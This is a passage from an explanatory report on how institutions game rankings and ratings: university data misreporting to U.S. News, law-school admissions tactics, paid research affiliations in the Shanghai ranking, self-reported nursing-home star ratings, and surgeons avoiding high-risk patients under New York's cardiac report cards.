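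A committee at Fox used to review the school's survey answers before submission. The dean, Moshe Porat, ended this practice in about mid-2013, leaving one employee to prepare the answers with little supervision. The school praised this employee in performance reviews for improvements in its rank as well as for compiling the data, so the person responsible for accuracy had a reason to want better numbers.

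In November 2016, U.S. News pointed out to Fox that the school had reported GMAT scores for all 198 new students, although its website said that some applicants could skip the test. The employee replied without addressing the discrepancy, and U.S. News still ranked the programme first for the next two years. After the false data came to light in 2018, U.S. News said that it relied on schools to report accurately and that Fox had completed its "data verification process", according to Inside Higher Ed. That process consisted of the school assuring U.S. News that its own data were accurate.

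The part-time MBA benefited too, rising from 53rd in 2014 to 7th in 2017. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Temple Business School Dean Sentenced to Over One Year in Prison* says enrolment in the two programmes grew dramatically and brought in millions of dollars a year in extra tuition. It is hard to tell how many of the additional students came because of the rank, but Porat advertised it to applicants and donors.

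Prosecutors charged Porat with wire fraud and conspiracy, alleging that he deceived applicants, students and donors into paying the school. A jury convicted him in November 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison and a $250,000 fine. Temple paid a $700,000 federal fine and set up a unit to verify its data, according to Poets&Quants for Execs' *Embracing Transparency After A Rankings Scandal*. By the time of the verdict, the online MBA had fallen to 100th place, Billy Penn reported.

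Prison is an unusual outcome, but misreporting was not confined to Temple and Columbia. In 2022, the Los Angeles Times reported that the University of Southern California's education school had omitted key data for U.S. News & World Report.

### How law schools reorganised around a formula

A university can also raise its rank without reporting anything false. In a 2007 article on law schools, Espeland and Sauder used the term "reactivity" for the way people change their behaviour because someone is measuring or evaluating them. They developed the idea in their 2016 book, *Engines of Anxiety*, for which they conducted over 200 interviews, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *New RSF Book Engines of Anxiety in the News*.

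Law schools reacted most visibly in admissions. U.S. News ranked them partly on the grades and LSAT (the American law school entrance test) scores of new full-time students. Some schools therefore moved applicants with lower scores into part-time or evening programmes, which did not count at the time. Others accepted more transfer students in the second year, when their scores no longer affected the ranking. The schools could collect tuition from these students without lowering their published averages. Some also encouraged applications from people they expected to reject, because a lower acceptance rate made a school look more selective.

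The formula also influenced how schools spent money. They gave more of their scholarship money to applicants with high test scores, which left less for those who needed help with tuition. They advertised their professors' achievements to the academics and lawyers who filled in the reputation survey, and some timed professors' leave to improve the student-faculty ratio. These tactics were mostly legal, but they took money and attention away from teaching.

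The most damaging change was in how law schools counted employed graduates. They had usually included only those who worked in law. But neither U.S. News nor the American Bar Association, which accredits law schools, had defined "employed", and some schools realised that they could count any job, including driving a taxi or serving fast food. Their reported employment rates rose sharply. Schools that kept the old definition fell in the rankings, so many of them adopted the looser one even if they thought it made the figure useless.

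Many law schools were soon reporting employment rates close to 100%, even when lawyers were struggling to find work. After the 2008 recession, some graduates with large debts and no legal job filed class-action lawsuits, arguing that the figures were false advertising. A few schools started the practice, and competition made it hard for the others to stay honest. AI developers could face similar pressure if one of them gained points by defining "deployment" more narrowly than its competitors.

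U.S. News and the American Bar Association later tightened the rules so that a job in a beauty salon no longer counted the same as one in a law firm. Sauder was not optimistic that this would end the manipulation. "It's a continual game," he said in GSRA's *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), an article about the book, because people look for new ways to game a measure when U.S. News improves it.

### The 2022 boycott and the new formulas

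In November 2022, Yale Law School, which had held first place for decades, announced that it would stop giving data to U.S. News. Harvard and several other leading law schools followed, and Harvard Medical School withdrew in January 2023. The law schools complained that the ranking discouraged them from supporting public-interest careers and from admitting promising students with lower test scores.

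U.S. News kept the boycotting schools in its law ranking, because it could use figures that law schools have to report to the American Bar Association. But in 2023 it changed its formula to give less weight to reputation surveys, grades and test scores, and more to whether graduates passed the bar exam and found jobs. It also stopped counting how much a school spent per student.

These changes made some of the old tactics less useful. A school gained less by offering scholarships to students with high test scores, and nothing by spending more to raise its ranking. Falsifying a number that it had to report to its accreditor would also be riskier than falsifying an answer to a magazine's survey.

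U.S. News may also have brought back an old problem when it began giving full credit for graduates in long-term, full-time fellowships funded by their own law school, if the work required a law licence or made use of the degree. The schools had a good argument for this change, because the fellowships let graduates work for charities that could not otherwise afford them. But hiring their own graduates was one of the tactics that Espeland and Sauder had documented. A rich school can improve its employment rate by funding more fellowships, and readers cannot tell from the figures alone whether it did so to help charities or to raise its rank.

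U.S. News revised its college ranking later in 2023 and dropped class size and terminal degrees, the two measures that Columbia had admitted misreporting. Colleges no longer had a reason to exaggerate those figures for the ranking, but they also lost a reason to keep classes small.

### Paying researchers for their affiliation

Rankings that do not rely on universities' own reports are harder to manipulate by lying, but universities can still pay to raise their scores. The Academic Ranking of World Universities, often called the Shanghai ranking, counts how many highly cited researchers work at each institution. The data company Clarivate identifies about 7,000 such researchers a year from citation records. Researchers say which institution they belong to, and some have accepted money to name an institution other than their own.

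*Science* reported in 2011 that Saudi universities were paying well-known scientists in Europe and the United States to list them as a second affiliation, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Saudi universities suffer from purge of list of highly cited researchers*. The scientists also promised to visit for a few days each year. King Abdulaziz University had 163 highly cited researchers on one count that included second affiliations. That put it second in the world, behind the University of California system with 198, according to Times Higher Education's *Secondary affiliations lift King Abdulaziz University in rankings*.

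The Shanghai ranking stopped counting second affiliations in 2014. That year, 129 highly cited researchers listed a Saudi institution as their second affiliation and 27 listed one as their first. By 2020, only ten listed one as their second affiliation, and by 2022, 109 listed one as their first, according to *The affiliation game of Saudi Arabian higher education & research institutions*, by the research consultancy SIRIS Academic. Of those 109, 75% also had an affiliation abroad, compared with between 0% and 13% in the other countries SIRIS examined. The rule change had apparently led many universities and researchers to swap the order of the two affiliations.

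The newspaper *El País* found that some researchers had taken money to switch their main affiliation without changing employers, and that an agency had earned commission for recruiting them. In 2023, the University of Córdoba in Spain suspended one of its chemists, Rafael Luque, for 13 years without pay for naming a Saudi university as his main affiliation.

Many researchers work at two institutions, so not every case was improper. SIRIS examined the histories of 139 researchers with ties to eight countries. About half had moved their original institution from first place to second after several years. Another 42% had named a Saudi university first for as long as they had been on the list, and SIRIS could not tell from the data whether it was their real employer.

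Universities had a strong incentive to pay highly cited researchers. SIRIS estimated that one more could move a lower-ranked university up more than 100 places. Other parts of the Shanghai ranking are harder to raise with money. For example, a university gets credit as an employer for a Nobel Prize only if the winner worked there when it was awarded, so hiring a past winner does not help.

### What happened after the exposure

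The number of highly cited researchers with a Saudi first affiliation fell sharply after the press coverage in 2023. The table separates King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), where foreign second affiliations were much less common, from the country's other institutions.

| Year | Saudi total | KAUST | Other Saudi institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 109 | 15 | 94 |
| 2023 | 76 | 18 | 58 |
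| 2024 | About 23 | 14 | About 9 |
| 2025 | About 27 | 16 | About 11 |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from SIRIS Academic's *A turning point for Saudi Arabian affiliations* (2023). The national totals for later years are calculated from KAUST's reported share. KAUST (2024) said its 14 researchers were 61% of the Saudi total, and KAUST (2025) said its 16 were 59%.

By 2025, Saudi Arabia's count was back to about its 2014 level. KAUST's count hardly changed after 2022, while the count for the other institutions fell by almost 90%. This is what one would expect if most of the lost researchers had never really worked in Saudi Arabia. Of KAUST's 16 researchers in 2025, 15 were on its faculty.

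Of the highly cited researchers who left the Saudi count in 2023, 13 switched their first affiliation to another country and 52 disappeared from Clarivate's list. SIRIS could not tell whether Clarivate had excluded those 52, their citations had fallen, or they had asked to leave the list after the bad publicity. King Abdulaziz University went from 31 highly cited researchers to 12 in a year, and SIRIS expected it to lose more than 50 places in the Shanghai ranking.

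### Citations and mass publication

Researchers can also manipulate citation counts by citing their own work excessively, forming groups that cite one another, or putting their names on an implausible number of papers. Clarivate has responded by excluding more people from its list each year, with about 500 excluded in 2022, 1,000 in 2023, over 2,000 in 2024 and 2,400 in 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers* (2025). The 2025 list has 6,868 people, so Clarivate excluded more than one person for every three it kept.

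The rising numbers do not necessarily mean that cheating has become more common. Clarivate applied some of its criteria by hand, and only to particular regions or fields, until 2025, when it applied them to everyone. That year it also stopped counting highly cited papers by authors it had excluded the year before. Only about 60% of the researchers on the 2024 list appeared again in 2025, down from the usual 70%.

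Clarivate ignores retracted papers when it counts citations, and it can exclude a researcher from its list of highly cited researchers if their work has been retracted over integrity concerns, a much heavier penalty than losing credit for one paper. In 2025, it also excluded 432 candidates for publishing at an extreme rate. Most were in China, and no other country except the United States had more than ten, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Hyperprolific authors’ omitted from highly cited researcher list* (2025). A high publication rate is only indirect evidence of misconduct, so a strict limit could exclude an honest researcher who runs a large laboratory.

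Mathematics was especially easy to manipulate because mathematicians publish relatively few papers, so a small group can push its members to the top by citing one another. One Saudi university's mathematics department came directly after Harvard's in a 2014 U.S. News ranking, two years after starting a postgraduate programme. Clarivate dropped mathematics from its list in 2023, after a single topic came to dominate the field and Clarivate found signs of citation manipulation.

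Mathematics returned to Clarivate's list in 2025 with 65 researchers. Clarivate had asked Domingo Docampo, a mathematician at the University of Vigo in Spain, to check its candidates with a separate method that considers the quality of the papers citing their work, and the two methods agreed. By then, honest mathematicians had been excluded from the list for two years.

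## Star ratings of American nursing homes

The American government can send inspectors into nursing homes, whereas U.S. News takes many of a college's figures on trust. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs federal health insurance for older and poorer people, has rated nursing homes from one to five stars since December 2008. About 1.2 million people live in the country's 14,700 nursing homes, according to KFF's *A Closer Look at Deficiencies in Nursing Homes* (2026).

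The stars combine inspectors' findings with data that homes originally reported themselves. Researchers have compared some of those reports with hospital bills, and CMS has replaced the homes' staffing figures with payroll records. These records make it possible to estimate how much homes misreported, which is much harder to do for AI developers.

### How a home gets its stars

A home's overall rating starts with its health inspections. State inspectors arrive unannounced about once a year, stay for several days and record breaches of federal rules. Breaches add points to a home's score, and a lower score is better. A breach can add from 0 points, if it could cause only minimal harm, to 175, if it is widespread and puts residents in immediate danger. In each state, the best 10% of homes get five stars, the worst 20% get one, and the rest are split evenly among two, three and four stars.

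Staffing and quality measures can then raise or lower the overall rating. The staffing rating depends on hours of nursing care per resident per day, and the quality rating depends on results such as the share of residents with pressure ulcers. CMS's *Design for Nursing Home Compare Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2009) explains that homes originally reported the data for both. They filled in a form covering their staffing for the two weeks before an inspection and assessed their own residents.

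Under the 2009 rules, a home gained a star if its staffing rating was four or five stars and higher than its inspection rating. It gained another for a five-star quality rating. It lost a star for a one-star rating in either staffing or quality. A home with one star for inspections could gain at most one star, because CMS did not want self-reported data to outweigh serious problems that inspectors had found.

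Suppose inspectors give three stars to a home with 100 residents, whose care needs are average. The home provides 3.2 hours of nursing care per resident per day, of which 0.25 hours come from registered nurses, the most highly trained. That earns two stars for staffing, which neither adds nor removes an overall star. Its quality rating is three stars, which also changes nothing:

3 + 0 + 0 = 3 stars

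The home then reports 30 hours a day of work by less qualified nurses as the work of registered nurses. Its total hours stay the same, but registered-nurse time rises on paper to 0.55 hours per resident. This meets the top threshold and gives the home four stars for staffing. Its employees also leave enough pressure ulcers and severe pain out of residents' assessments to get five stars for quality:

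3 + 1 + 1 = 5 stars

Residents receive the same care as before, and the inspectors have not changed their judgement. A home that really hired more registered nurses and prevented pressure ulcers would get the same five stars, so a family could not tell the two homes apart from the website.

### Likely inflators in California

*Five-star ratings for sub-par service*, by Yaraghi, Han and Gopal, found that more and more homes were reporting high scores for staffing and quality. Inspection stars could not show whether care had also improved, because CMS gives five stars to the same share of homes in each state regardless of the homes' general standard. Any national rise in overall ratings therefore had to come from the scores that homes reported themselves.

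In *Winning at All Costs*, Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2018) looked for inflated ratings among 1,219 California homes from 2009 to 2013. They combined the star ratings with the homes' financial reports and with complaints to the state health department. They used the homes that showed no evidence of inflation to build a model of what rating a home should get. According to NIHCM (2017), a healthcare research foundation, they classed a home as a likely inflator if its rating was above the highest one the model predicted.

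At least 6% of homes were inflating their self-reported measures, according to UConn Today's *Some Nursing Homes are Inflating Their Medicare Ratings*. That would be about 73 homes in the sample. The method is indirect, since nobody checked these homes' forms against their records. It could wrongly flag an unusually good home, and it would miss one that exaggerated only slightly.

The New York Times found signs of a larger problem in March 2021. From 2017 to 2019, inspectors cited about 5,700 homes, more than a third of the total, for misreporting data on residents' wellbeing, according to a summary by Advisory Board (2021), a healthcare research company. Nearly 800 of them had high overall ratings. Federal auditors did not look more closely at the rest of a home's data even after inspectors found errors. A citation does not show that a home meant to deceive anyone, so the number of cited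 homes is not an estimate of how many misreported deliberately.

### Falls and pressure ulcers in hospital records

When a nursing home resident breaks a hip in a fall and goes to hospital, the hospital puts the diagnosis on its bill to Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, and the home must report the fall in its assessment of the resident. The home has a reason to leave the fall out because CMS uses the assessments to calculate the home's quality rating, but the home does not control the hospital's bill.

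*Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* (Sanghavi and Chen, 2023) matched the two records for 13,179 homes from 2011 to 2017. It counted only residents who returned to the same home within a day of leaving hospital, so the home was likely to know what had happened. Homes had reported 60.0% of 98,669 falls with major injury and 67.7% of 39,894 serious pressure ulcers. Two earlier studies using the same approach found reporting rates of 58% and 55%.

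Homes that reported few of their falls had higher quality ratings than homes that reported nearly all of them:

| Average for long-stay residents' homes | Reported under half of serious falls | Reported at least 80% of serious falls |
|---|---|---|
| Share of serious falls reported | 33.0% | 94.3% |
| Hospital stays for serious falls per 100 residents | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Quality stars | 3.69 | 3.52 |
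| Staffing stars | 2.98 | 3.21 |
| Inspection stars | 2.69 | 2.84 |
| Overall stars | 3.08 | 3.22 |

Residents of homes that reported few falls went to hospital for serious falls at almost the same rate as residents of homes that reported more. The difference in quality stars between the two groups is small, partly because falls are only one of many measures. Homes that reported few falls did worse on staffing and inspections, so their overall ratings were still lower. By contrast, homes that reported few pressure ulcers had better ratings for quality, for inspections and overall.

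Carelessness may explain some of the missing reports. In states where homes reported a larger share of their falls, they tended to report a smaller share of their pressure ulcers, which would be surprising if the same dishonest homes were hiding both. But a home that keeps careful records is at a disadvantage whether its competitors are dishonest or disorganised.

Reporting had not improved by the time the federal health department's inspector general examined it. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) found that homes had failed to report nearly 18,400 of about 42,000 falls that put Medicare patients in hospital between July 2022 and June 2023. The unreported share ranged from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC, according to LTCCC's *Senior Care Policy Brief* (2025), a newsletter from an advocacy group for residents.

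HHS OIG found that the homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report their falls. A family that chose a home for its low fall rate might therefore end up in one that reported fewer of its falls. The stars still give some information about safety, since serious falls were more common in homes with fewer stars, according to *OIG Reports Examine Trends in Nursing Home Fall Incidents and Underreporting*, a summary of the findings by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory.

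Inspection ratings have gaps too. Later in 2021, The New York Times found at least 2,700 dangerous incidents that CMS had not counted in its ratings, according to an extract posted by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group. Inspectors are independent of the homes but can still be under pressure to go easy on them. Oklahoma's inspection agency called nursing homes its "clients", and inspectors in Pennsylvania complained that they had been told to be "kinder and gentler".

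### The switch to payroll records

In 2018, CMS switched the ratings from homes' own staffing forms to payroll records, which show each employee's daily hours. This was close to a natural experiment because the data source changed while the homes and their employees stayed the same.

Kaiser Health News reported in July 2018 that seven in ten homes had lower staffing under the payroll method than under the old one, with an average decrease of 12%. That month, CMS cut almost 1,400 homes, about one in eleven, to one star for staffing because they had gone too many days without a registered nurse or had not submitted payroll data to prove otherwise. One star for staffing also takes a star off a home's overall rating, unless it already has only one.

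Some or all of the 12% decrease may have causes other than invented hours. The old form covered only the two weeks before an inspection, while payroll records cover the whole quarter. Inspections are unannounced, but they come about once a year and rarely more than 15 months apart, so a manager can guess when the next one is due and schedule extra nurses. A home that did this could fill in the form truthfully and still mislead readers about the rest of the year. Payroll records also leave out unpaid overtime, so they can understate the care residents receive.

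Payroll data let CMS measure aspects of staffing that the old form did not show. CMS's *Design for Care Compare Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2023) describes how the agency added weekend staffing and staff turnover to the rating in July 2022. A home can no longer fully make up for low weekend staffing with higher staffing on weekdays. CMS identifies departures from the payroll data, counting someone as having left after 60 consecutive days without work, so a home cannot improve its turnover rate by delaying the paperwork.

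A home now gets one star for staffing if it submits no data, or if it has residents but no registered nurse on four or more days in a quarter. CMS also audits the records and gives a home one star for three months if it finds significant discrepancies or the home doesn't respond.

Homes can still submit false payroll data. An inspector general's audit published in June 2026 found nearly half of the sampled items unsupported, according to LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit care providers. Homes had reported hours that nobody worked, as well as meal breaks, training and work by nurses without the proper licence. Some also left out hours that employees had worked and been paid for, which would lower their ratings.

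The auditors estimated that homes had reported about 938,000 unsupported registered-nurse hours in one month of 2024, according to LTCCC (2026). That averages about two hours a day for each of the 14,700 homes, or roughly 0.03 hours a day per resident. The 2023 cut-offs for scoring registered-nurse time are at least 0.07 hours apart, so an average error would usually leave a home's score unchanged. Homes with much larger errors could still gain a star. The auditors also found that CMS had not made sure homes corrected problems it already knew about.

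### Schizophrenia diagnoses

Nursing homes sometimes give residents with dementia antipsychotic drugs to keep them quiet, and these drugs can kill them. CMS therefore rates homes on the share of long-stay residents who receive the drugs. The measure excludes residents with schizophrenia, for whom the drugs may be appropriate, so a home can improve its rating on the measure by diagnosing more residents with schizophrenia.

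If 20 of a home's 100 long-stay residents take antipsychotics, its rate is 20%. If a doctor then gives ten of those 20 a false diagnosis of schizophrenia, they drop out of both numbers:

10 / 90 = 11%

The home's rate falls by almost half, although every resident takes the same drugs as before. The false diagnosis can also harm residents directly. In March 2026, the inspector general published two reports based on 40 nursing home inspections. Inspectors found homes that added schizophrenia diagnoses to keep residents out of the drug measure, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *HHS watchdog flags antipsychotic misuse in nursing homes*. Some residents did not get proper evaluation or treatment for their real conditions. Forty inspections cannot show how common this is, but they show that a rating meant to discourage drugging can lead to worse medical care.

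CMS began auditing these diagnoses in January 2023. If it finds that a home coded them inaccurately, it cuts the home's quality rating to one star for six months, which also lowers the overall rating by one star. It also hides the home's antipsychotic figure for a year. CMS may impose a lighter penalty on a home that admits to miscoding before the audit starts.

In January 2026, CMS also changed the measure to count antipsychotics found in insurance claims as well as in homes' own assessments, and to use claims to check the diagnoses that exclude residents from the measure. CMS calculated in *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025) that the change would raise the national rate from 14.64% to 16.98%. Dishonest reporting does not explain all of the increase, because claims can show drugs prescribed outside the seven days that homes' assessments cover.

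The new measure initially penalised some homes by counting residents with a history of schizophrenia whom CMS should have excluded. CMS corrected this in April, according to *CMS Releases Updated Five-Star Quality Rating Program Technical User’s Guide*, a notice from the nursing home trade association AHCA/NCAL. CMS said the effect on ratings was not significant.

### Whether care improved

Insurance claims make it harder for a home to get five stars for quality by misreporting alone. After 2016, CMS added five measures based on claims, such as how often residents go to hospital. By 2023, homes' own assessments still supplied up to 1,353 of the 2,300 possible quality points, or about 59%. A home with perfect scores on all of these and the worst possible scores on the claims measures would get

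1,353 + 95 = 1,448 points

That was enough for four stars but 75 points short of five. A home can also game claims, for instance by not sending sick residents to hospital, but this is riskier than leaving a fall off a form because a resident could die.

CMS regularly raises the quality thresholds by half of the average improvement in homes' scores. It did so again in July 2026, using scores from January 2025 to April 2026, according to AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Updates Five-Star Technical User’s Guide for July 2026 Refresh*. This slows the inflation of ratings, but the thresholds rise by the same amount whether homes improve their care or only their reports. If half of all homes each added 80 points by misreporting and the others stayed the same, the average would rise by 40 points and the thresholds by 20. An honest home less than 20 points above a threshold would then lose a star.

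There is better evidence that the stars influenced families than that they improved care. In California, quality influenced people's choice of nursing home more after the stars appeared than before. Younger and better-educated residents responded more to quality, as did those without dementia. But quality still had very little influence on the average choice, and other changes over the same years may explain part of the increase.

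Homes that wanted more stars may have hired more nurses or cut back on sedatives. Higher self-reported scores don't prove that they did, because the same incentive would have encouraged them to misreport. Hospital records are more reliable, and they show many serious falls that homes never reported.

### The rules in 2026

An inspection can also be too old to show what a home is like now. Inspections stopped for more than a year during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the federal inspection budget has not grown since 2015, although complaint investigations have increased by over 20%. Some ratings therefore relied on inspections more than 45 months old. In July 2025, CMS began using each home's two most recent standard inspections instead of three, with 75% of the weight on the latest. It expected about 80% of homes to keep the same inspection rating.

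That summer, CMS also paused updates to inspection ratings while it checked its data, leaving the July 30 figures on the website (CMS, 2025).

CMS still compares homes only with others in their own state, because inspectors are stricter in some states than in others. Under the August 2026 cut-offs in CMS's *Nursing Home Compare Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2026), a home with 50 inspection points would get one star in Kentucky and four in neighbouring West Virginia. The method protects homes in strict states, but a family looking on both sides of the border could easily mistake a difference between inspectors for a difference in care.

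The formula for the overall rating is also stricter than in 2009. Since July 2022, only a five-star staffing rating has earned an extra star, so the home that relabelled its nurses' hours would now get four stars overall even if nobody caught it. The Trump administration has rescinded a Biden-era rule on nursing home staffing, so homes have one less reason, apart from the stars, to hire nurses.

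## Ratings of hospitals and surgeons

Ratings that count deaths should be among the hardest to game, because a death in a hospital is harder to hide than a fall in a nursing home, which staff can leave off a form. In December 1990, New York State's health department began publishing death rates for every hospital that performed coronary artery bypass surgery, in which surgeons use a vein or artery from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blockage in the heart's arteries. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published its own figures for hospitals and surgeons that November. Surgeons could still influence which patients the figures covered and how sick those patients appeared to be.

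### Adjusting for how sick the patients are

A hospital that accepts the sickest patients will lose more of them even if its surgeons are excellent. New York therefore compares each hospital's deaths with the number it would expect among similar patients. The New York State Department of Health's *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018) explains the method. Hospitals report about 40 characteristics of each patient, such as age and kidney failure. From the records of thousands of patients, the department calculates how strongly each characteristic predicts death, and then estimates each patient's chance of dying. The average of these chances is the hospital's expected death rate, and its adjusted rate is

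(actual rate / expected rate) × statewide rate

The statewide rate in 2015 was 1.56%, counting deaths in hospital or within 30 days of surgery.

| Hospital | Operations | Deaths | Actual rate | Expected rate | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewYork-Presbyterian/Columbia | 387 | 8 | 2.07% | 2.06% | 1.56% |
| Buffalo General | 474 | 10 | 2.11% | 1.25% | 2.62% |
| University Hospital Brooklyn | 36 | 6 | 16.67% | 2.06% | 12.60% |

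Columbia and Buffalo General had almost the same actual death rate, but Columbia's patients were much sicker. Columbia lost about as many patients as the department expected, while Buffalo General lost nearly 70% more than expected.

Even so, the department could not conclude that Buffalo General was worse than average. Ten deaths in 474 operations could have been bad luck, and the statewide rate fell within the range of uncertainty around the hospital's adjusted rate, 1.26% to 4.82%. Of the 38 hospitals that performed the operation that year, only University Hospital Brooklyn had a rate that differed from the state's by more than chance would explain.

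### Recording patients as sicker

A hospital can lower its adjusted rate by raising its expected one. Suppose Buffalo General had recorded more illnesses in its patients' files, so that its expected rate matched Columbia's:

(2.11 / 2.06) × 1.56% = 1.60%

Recording more of its patients' illnesses could have lowered Buffalo General's adjusted rate from 2.62% to 1.60% with the same ten deaths. There is no evidence that the hospital did this, and recording more illnesses is not always dishonest. A hospital that has been leaving illnesses out of its records gets an unfairly high adjusted rate until it starts including them.

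The department looks for hospitals that report a risk factor unusually often, compares their data with other state databases and reads a sample of medical records. If it finds serious errors, the hospital must correct them and faces further monitoring. The department still warns that differences in how hospitals record risk factors can make an adjusted rate a poor guide to quality.

### Turning away the sickest patients

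An adjusted rate can mislead even if every record is accurate, because a surgeon who examines a patient learns things the records leave out. For example, two patients' records may both list diabetes even though one patient has a far more dangerous case.

A hypothetical surgeon has 100 patients in a state where 2% of patients die. Ninety of them have a 1% risk of dying. The state's formula gives the other ten a 10% risk, but their true risk is 20% because they are frailer than their records indicate.

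Expected deaths: (90 × 1%) + (10 × 10%) = 1.9

Likely deaths: (90 × 1%) + (10 × 20%) = 2.9

Adjusted rate: (2.9 / 1.9) × 2% = 3.1%

If the surgeon turns those ten patients away, expected and likely deaths are both 0.9 and the adjusted rate falls to 2%, though the surgeon is no more skilled than before. Some of the ten may die without the operation, but their deaths will not count in any surgeon's rate.

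Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, argue that surgeons would be tempted to avoid sick patients even if the ratings' adjustment for patients' health were right on average. Results vary more among sick patients, and a few unlucky deaths can damage a surgeon's reputation more than a few lucky survivals can improve it. Weak surgeons have another reason to prefer healthy patients, since almost any competent surgeon will get good results with them.

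In a survey that Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein published in 1996, 63% of cardiac surgeons said that because of report cards they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. Among cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59% said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. A later survey covered New York doctors' use of angioplasty, in which a doctor opens a blocked artery with a balloon instead of operating. Almost 80% of respondents said that published death rates had influenced their decisions about high-risk patients (Robeznieks, 2005, *Publication of mortality data affects angioplasty rates*).

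### What happened to heart patients

Surveys cannot show how many patients went without treatment or what happened to them. Neither can a study of surgery patients alone, because it leaves out everyone whom surgeons turned away. Dranove and colleagues avoided this problem by also studying heart attack patients. Because a heart attack is an emergency, people who survive long enough usually reach hospital whether or not surgeons' death rates are published.

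The study used insurance records from 1987 to 1994 for about 1.8 million older Americans who had heart attacks and almost a million who had bypass surgery. It compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania after the report cards appeared with changes in other states over the same period. It estimated how sick patients were beforehand from the cost of their hospital care in the previous year.

Surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania shifted towards healthier patients. Between 1990 and 1994, the average cost of bypass patients' earlier hospital care fell by 7% in the two states, from $4,850 to $4,511, and hardly changed in the rest of the country. Among heart attack patients, it rose by 8% to 9% both in the two states and elsewhere. The fall therefore reflected a change in which patients had surgery rather than an improvement in the health of heart patients generally.

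Heart attack patients in the two states became slightly more likely to have a bypass, but the additional operations all went to patients who had not been in hospital the year before. These healthier patients benefited only a little. Patients who had been in hospital the year before were sicker to begin with, and they did worse than the trend in other states would have predicted:

| Sicker patients, within a year of a heart attack | Typical rate | Estimated effect of report cards |
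|---|---|---|
| Had angioplasty | 8.8% | Down 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points |
| Returned to hospital with heart failure | 9.4% | Up about 2.3 percentage points |
| Returned to hospital with another heart attack | 5.5% | Up about 0.5 percentage points |

Their death rate rose by about 0.8 percentage points under one assumption about when the New York report cards took effect, but did not clearly change under another. Hospital spending also rose. This result was weaker when Dranove and colleagues compared the two states only with their neighbours, but the harm to sicker patients remained large.

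Dranove and colleagues then repeated the analysis using only patients who had bypass surgery, as earlier researchers had done. This time the report cards seemed to have reduced deaths within a year by about one percentage point. The policy looked like a failure only when the researchers counted everyone who might have needed surgery, not just the patients whom surgeons had accepted.

The report cards did have one apparent benefit. Teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues assumed were better on average, began to treat a larger share of the sickest heart attack patients. The researchers still concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Their data cover only the first few years, and they acknowledged that hospitals might improve over a longer period.

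### Whether surgery became safer

Other researchers found that the report cards had saved lives. Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998), in *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling*, estimated that the programme had cut older patients' deaths within 30 days of surgery by 0.7 percentage points. But they studied only patients who had surgery, so their result may partly reflect surgeons choosing healthier ones.

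*The Role of Information in Medical Markets* (Cutler, Huckman and Landrum, 2004) provides better evidence that some hospitals improved. The study covered New York hospitals from 1991 to 1999 and measured what happened after the state first identified a hospital as significantly worse than average. The average adjusted death rate at the identified hospitals was 3.82% beforehand and fell by about 1.2 percentage points in the following year. The improvement lasted about three years.

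The hospitals achieved this without operating on fewer high-risk patients. They performed about five fewer bypass operations a month, or a tenth of an average hospital's total, but the drop was mostly among healthier patients. Some of these patients, or their doctors, may have chosen a better hospital.

Still, these results are not conclusive. Cutler and colleagues judged patients' risk from the same records that the state used. If hospitals had started recording patients as sicker, the number counted as high-risk would have held steady and adjusted death rates would have fallen, even if surgery had not changed. Luck may also explain some of the improvement, because a hospital is most likely to get a bad rating after an unusually bad year and will probably do better afterwards anyway.

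Death rates also fell in Massachusetts, which had no report cards. Cutler and colleagues cite research by William Ghali and others showing that the decline there between 1990 and 1992 was not significantly different from the decline in New York. In Cleveland, which published ratings, hospitals with unusually good or bad results for six common conditions showed no significant difference in later improvement, according to a systematic review, *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*.

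Report cards can also make surgery safer by driving out weak surgeons, even if no individual surgeon improves. According to MDedge, Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein examined New York's data from 1989 to 2002. They found no sign that patients were moving to hospitals with better ratings, but surgeons with poor ratings were more likely to retire or stop practising.

New York's health department says that many hospitals found and fixed problems in their care after seeing their results. It also says that hospitals "refined patient criteria", which could mean that they stopped performing operations likely to do more harm than good, or that they turned away people who needed surgery.

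There is fairly good evidence that public ratings lead badly rated hospitals to improve their care and also make surgeons across a state more reluctant to accept the frailest patients. The two effects can occur together, and either would lower the published death rates, so those rates cannot show how much each effect contributed.

### Leaving the riskiest patients out

New York eventually changed its rules to give surgeons less reason to refuse dying patients. Since 2006, the state's public reports have excluded patients who were in cardiogenic shock before surgery. These patients have dangerously low blood pressure and a high risk of death, but surgery may be their best chance of survival. The exclusion removed 610 operations, or 1% of the total, from the 2013–2015 report.

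A surgeon can now accept a patient in shock without worrying about the published death rate, but the public no longer learns which hospitals treat these patients well. A hospital could also remove a likely death from its figures by recording a borderline patient as in shock, so the state has to check that diagnosis too.

Dranove and colleagues instead suggested rating hospitals on everyone who arrives with a given illness, not only those who have a particular operation. A hospital that refused to operate on a heart attack patient would still be rated on what happened to that patient. Pennsylvania later introduced a report card for heart attacks.

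### England's star ratings

England's health service had long waiting times for decades before the government started to rate the organisations that ran it. From 2001 to 2005, hospitals, ambulance services and other health organisations received an annual rating of zero to three stars. The last ratings came out in July 2005 (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*).

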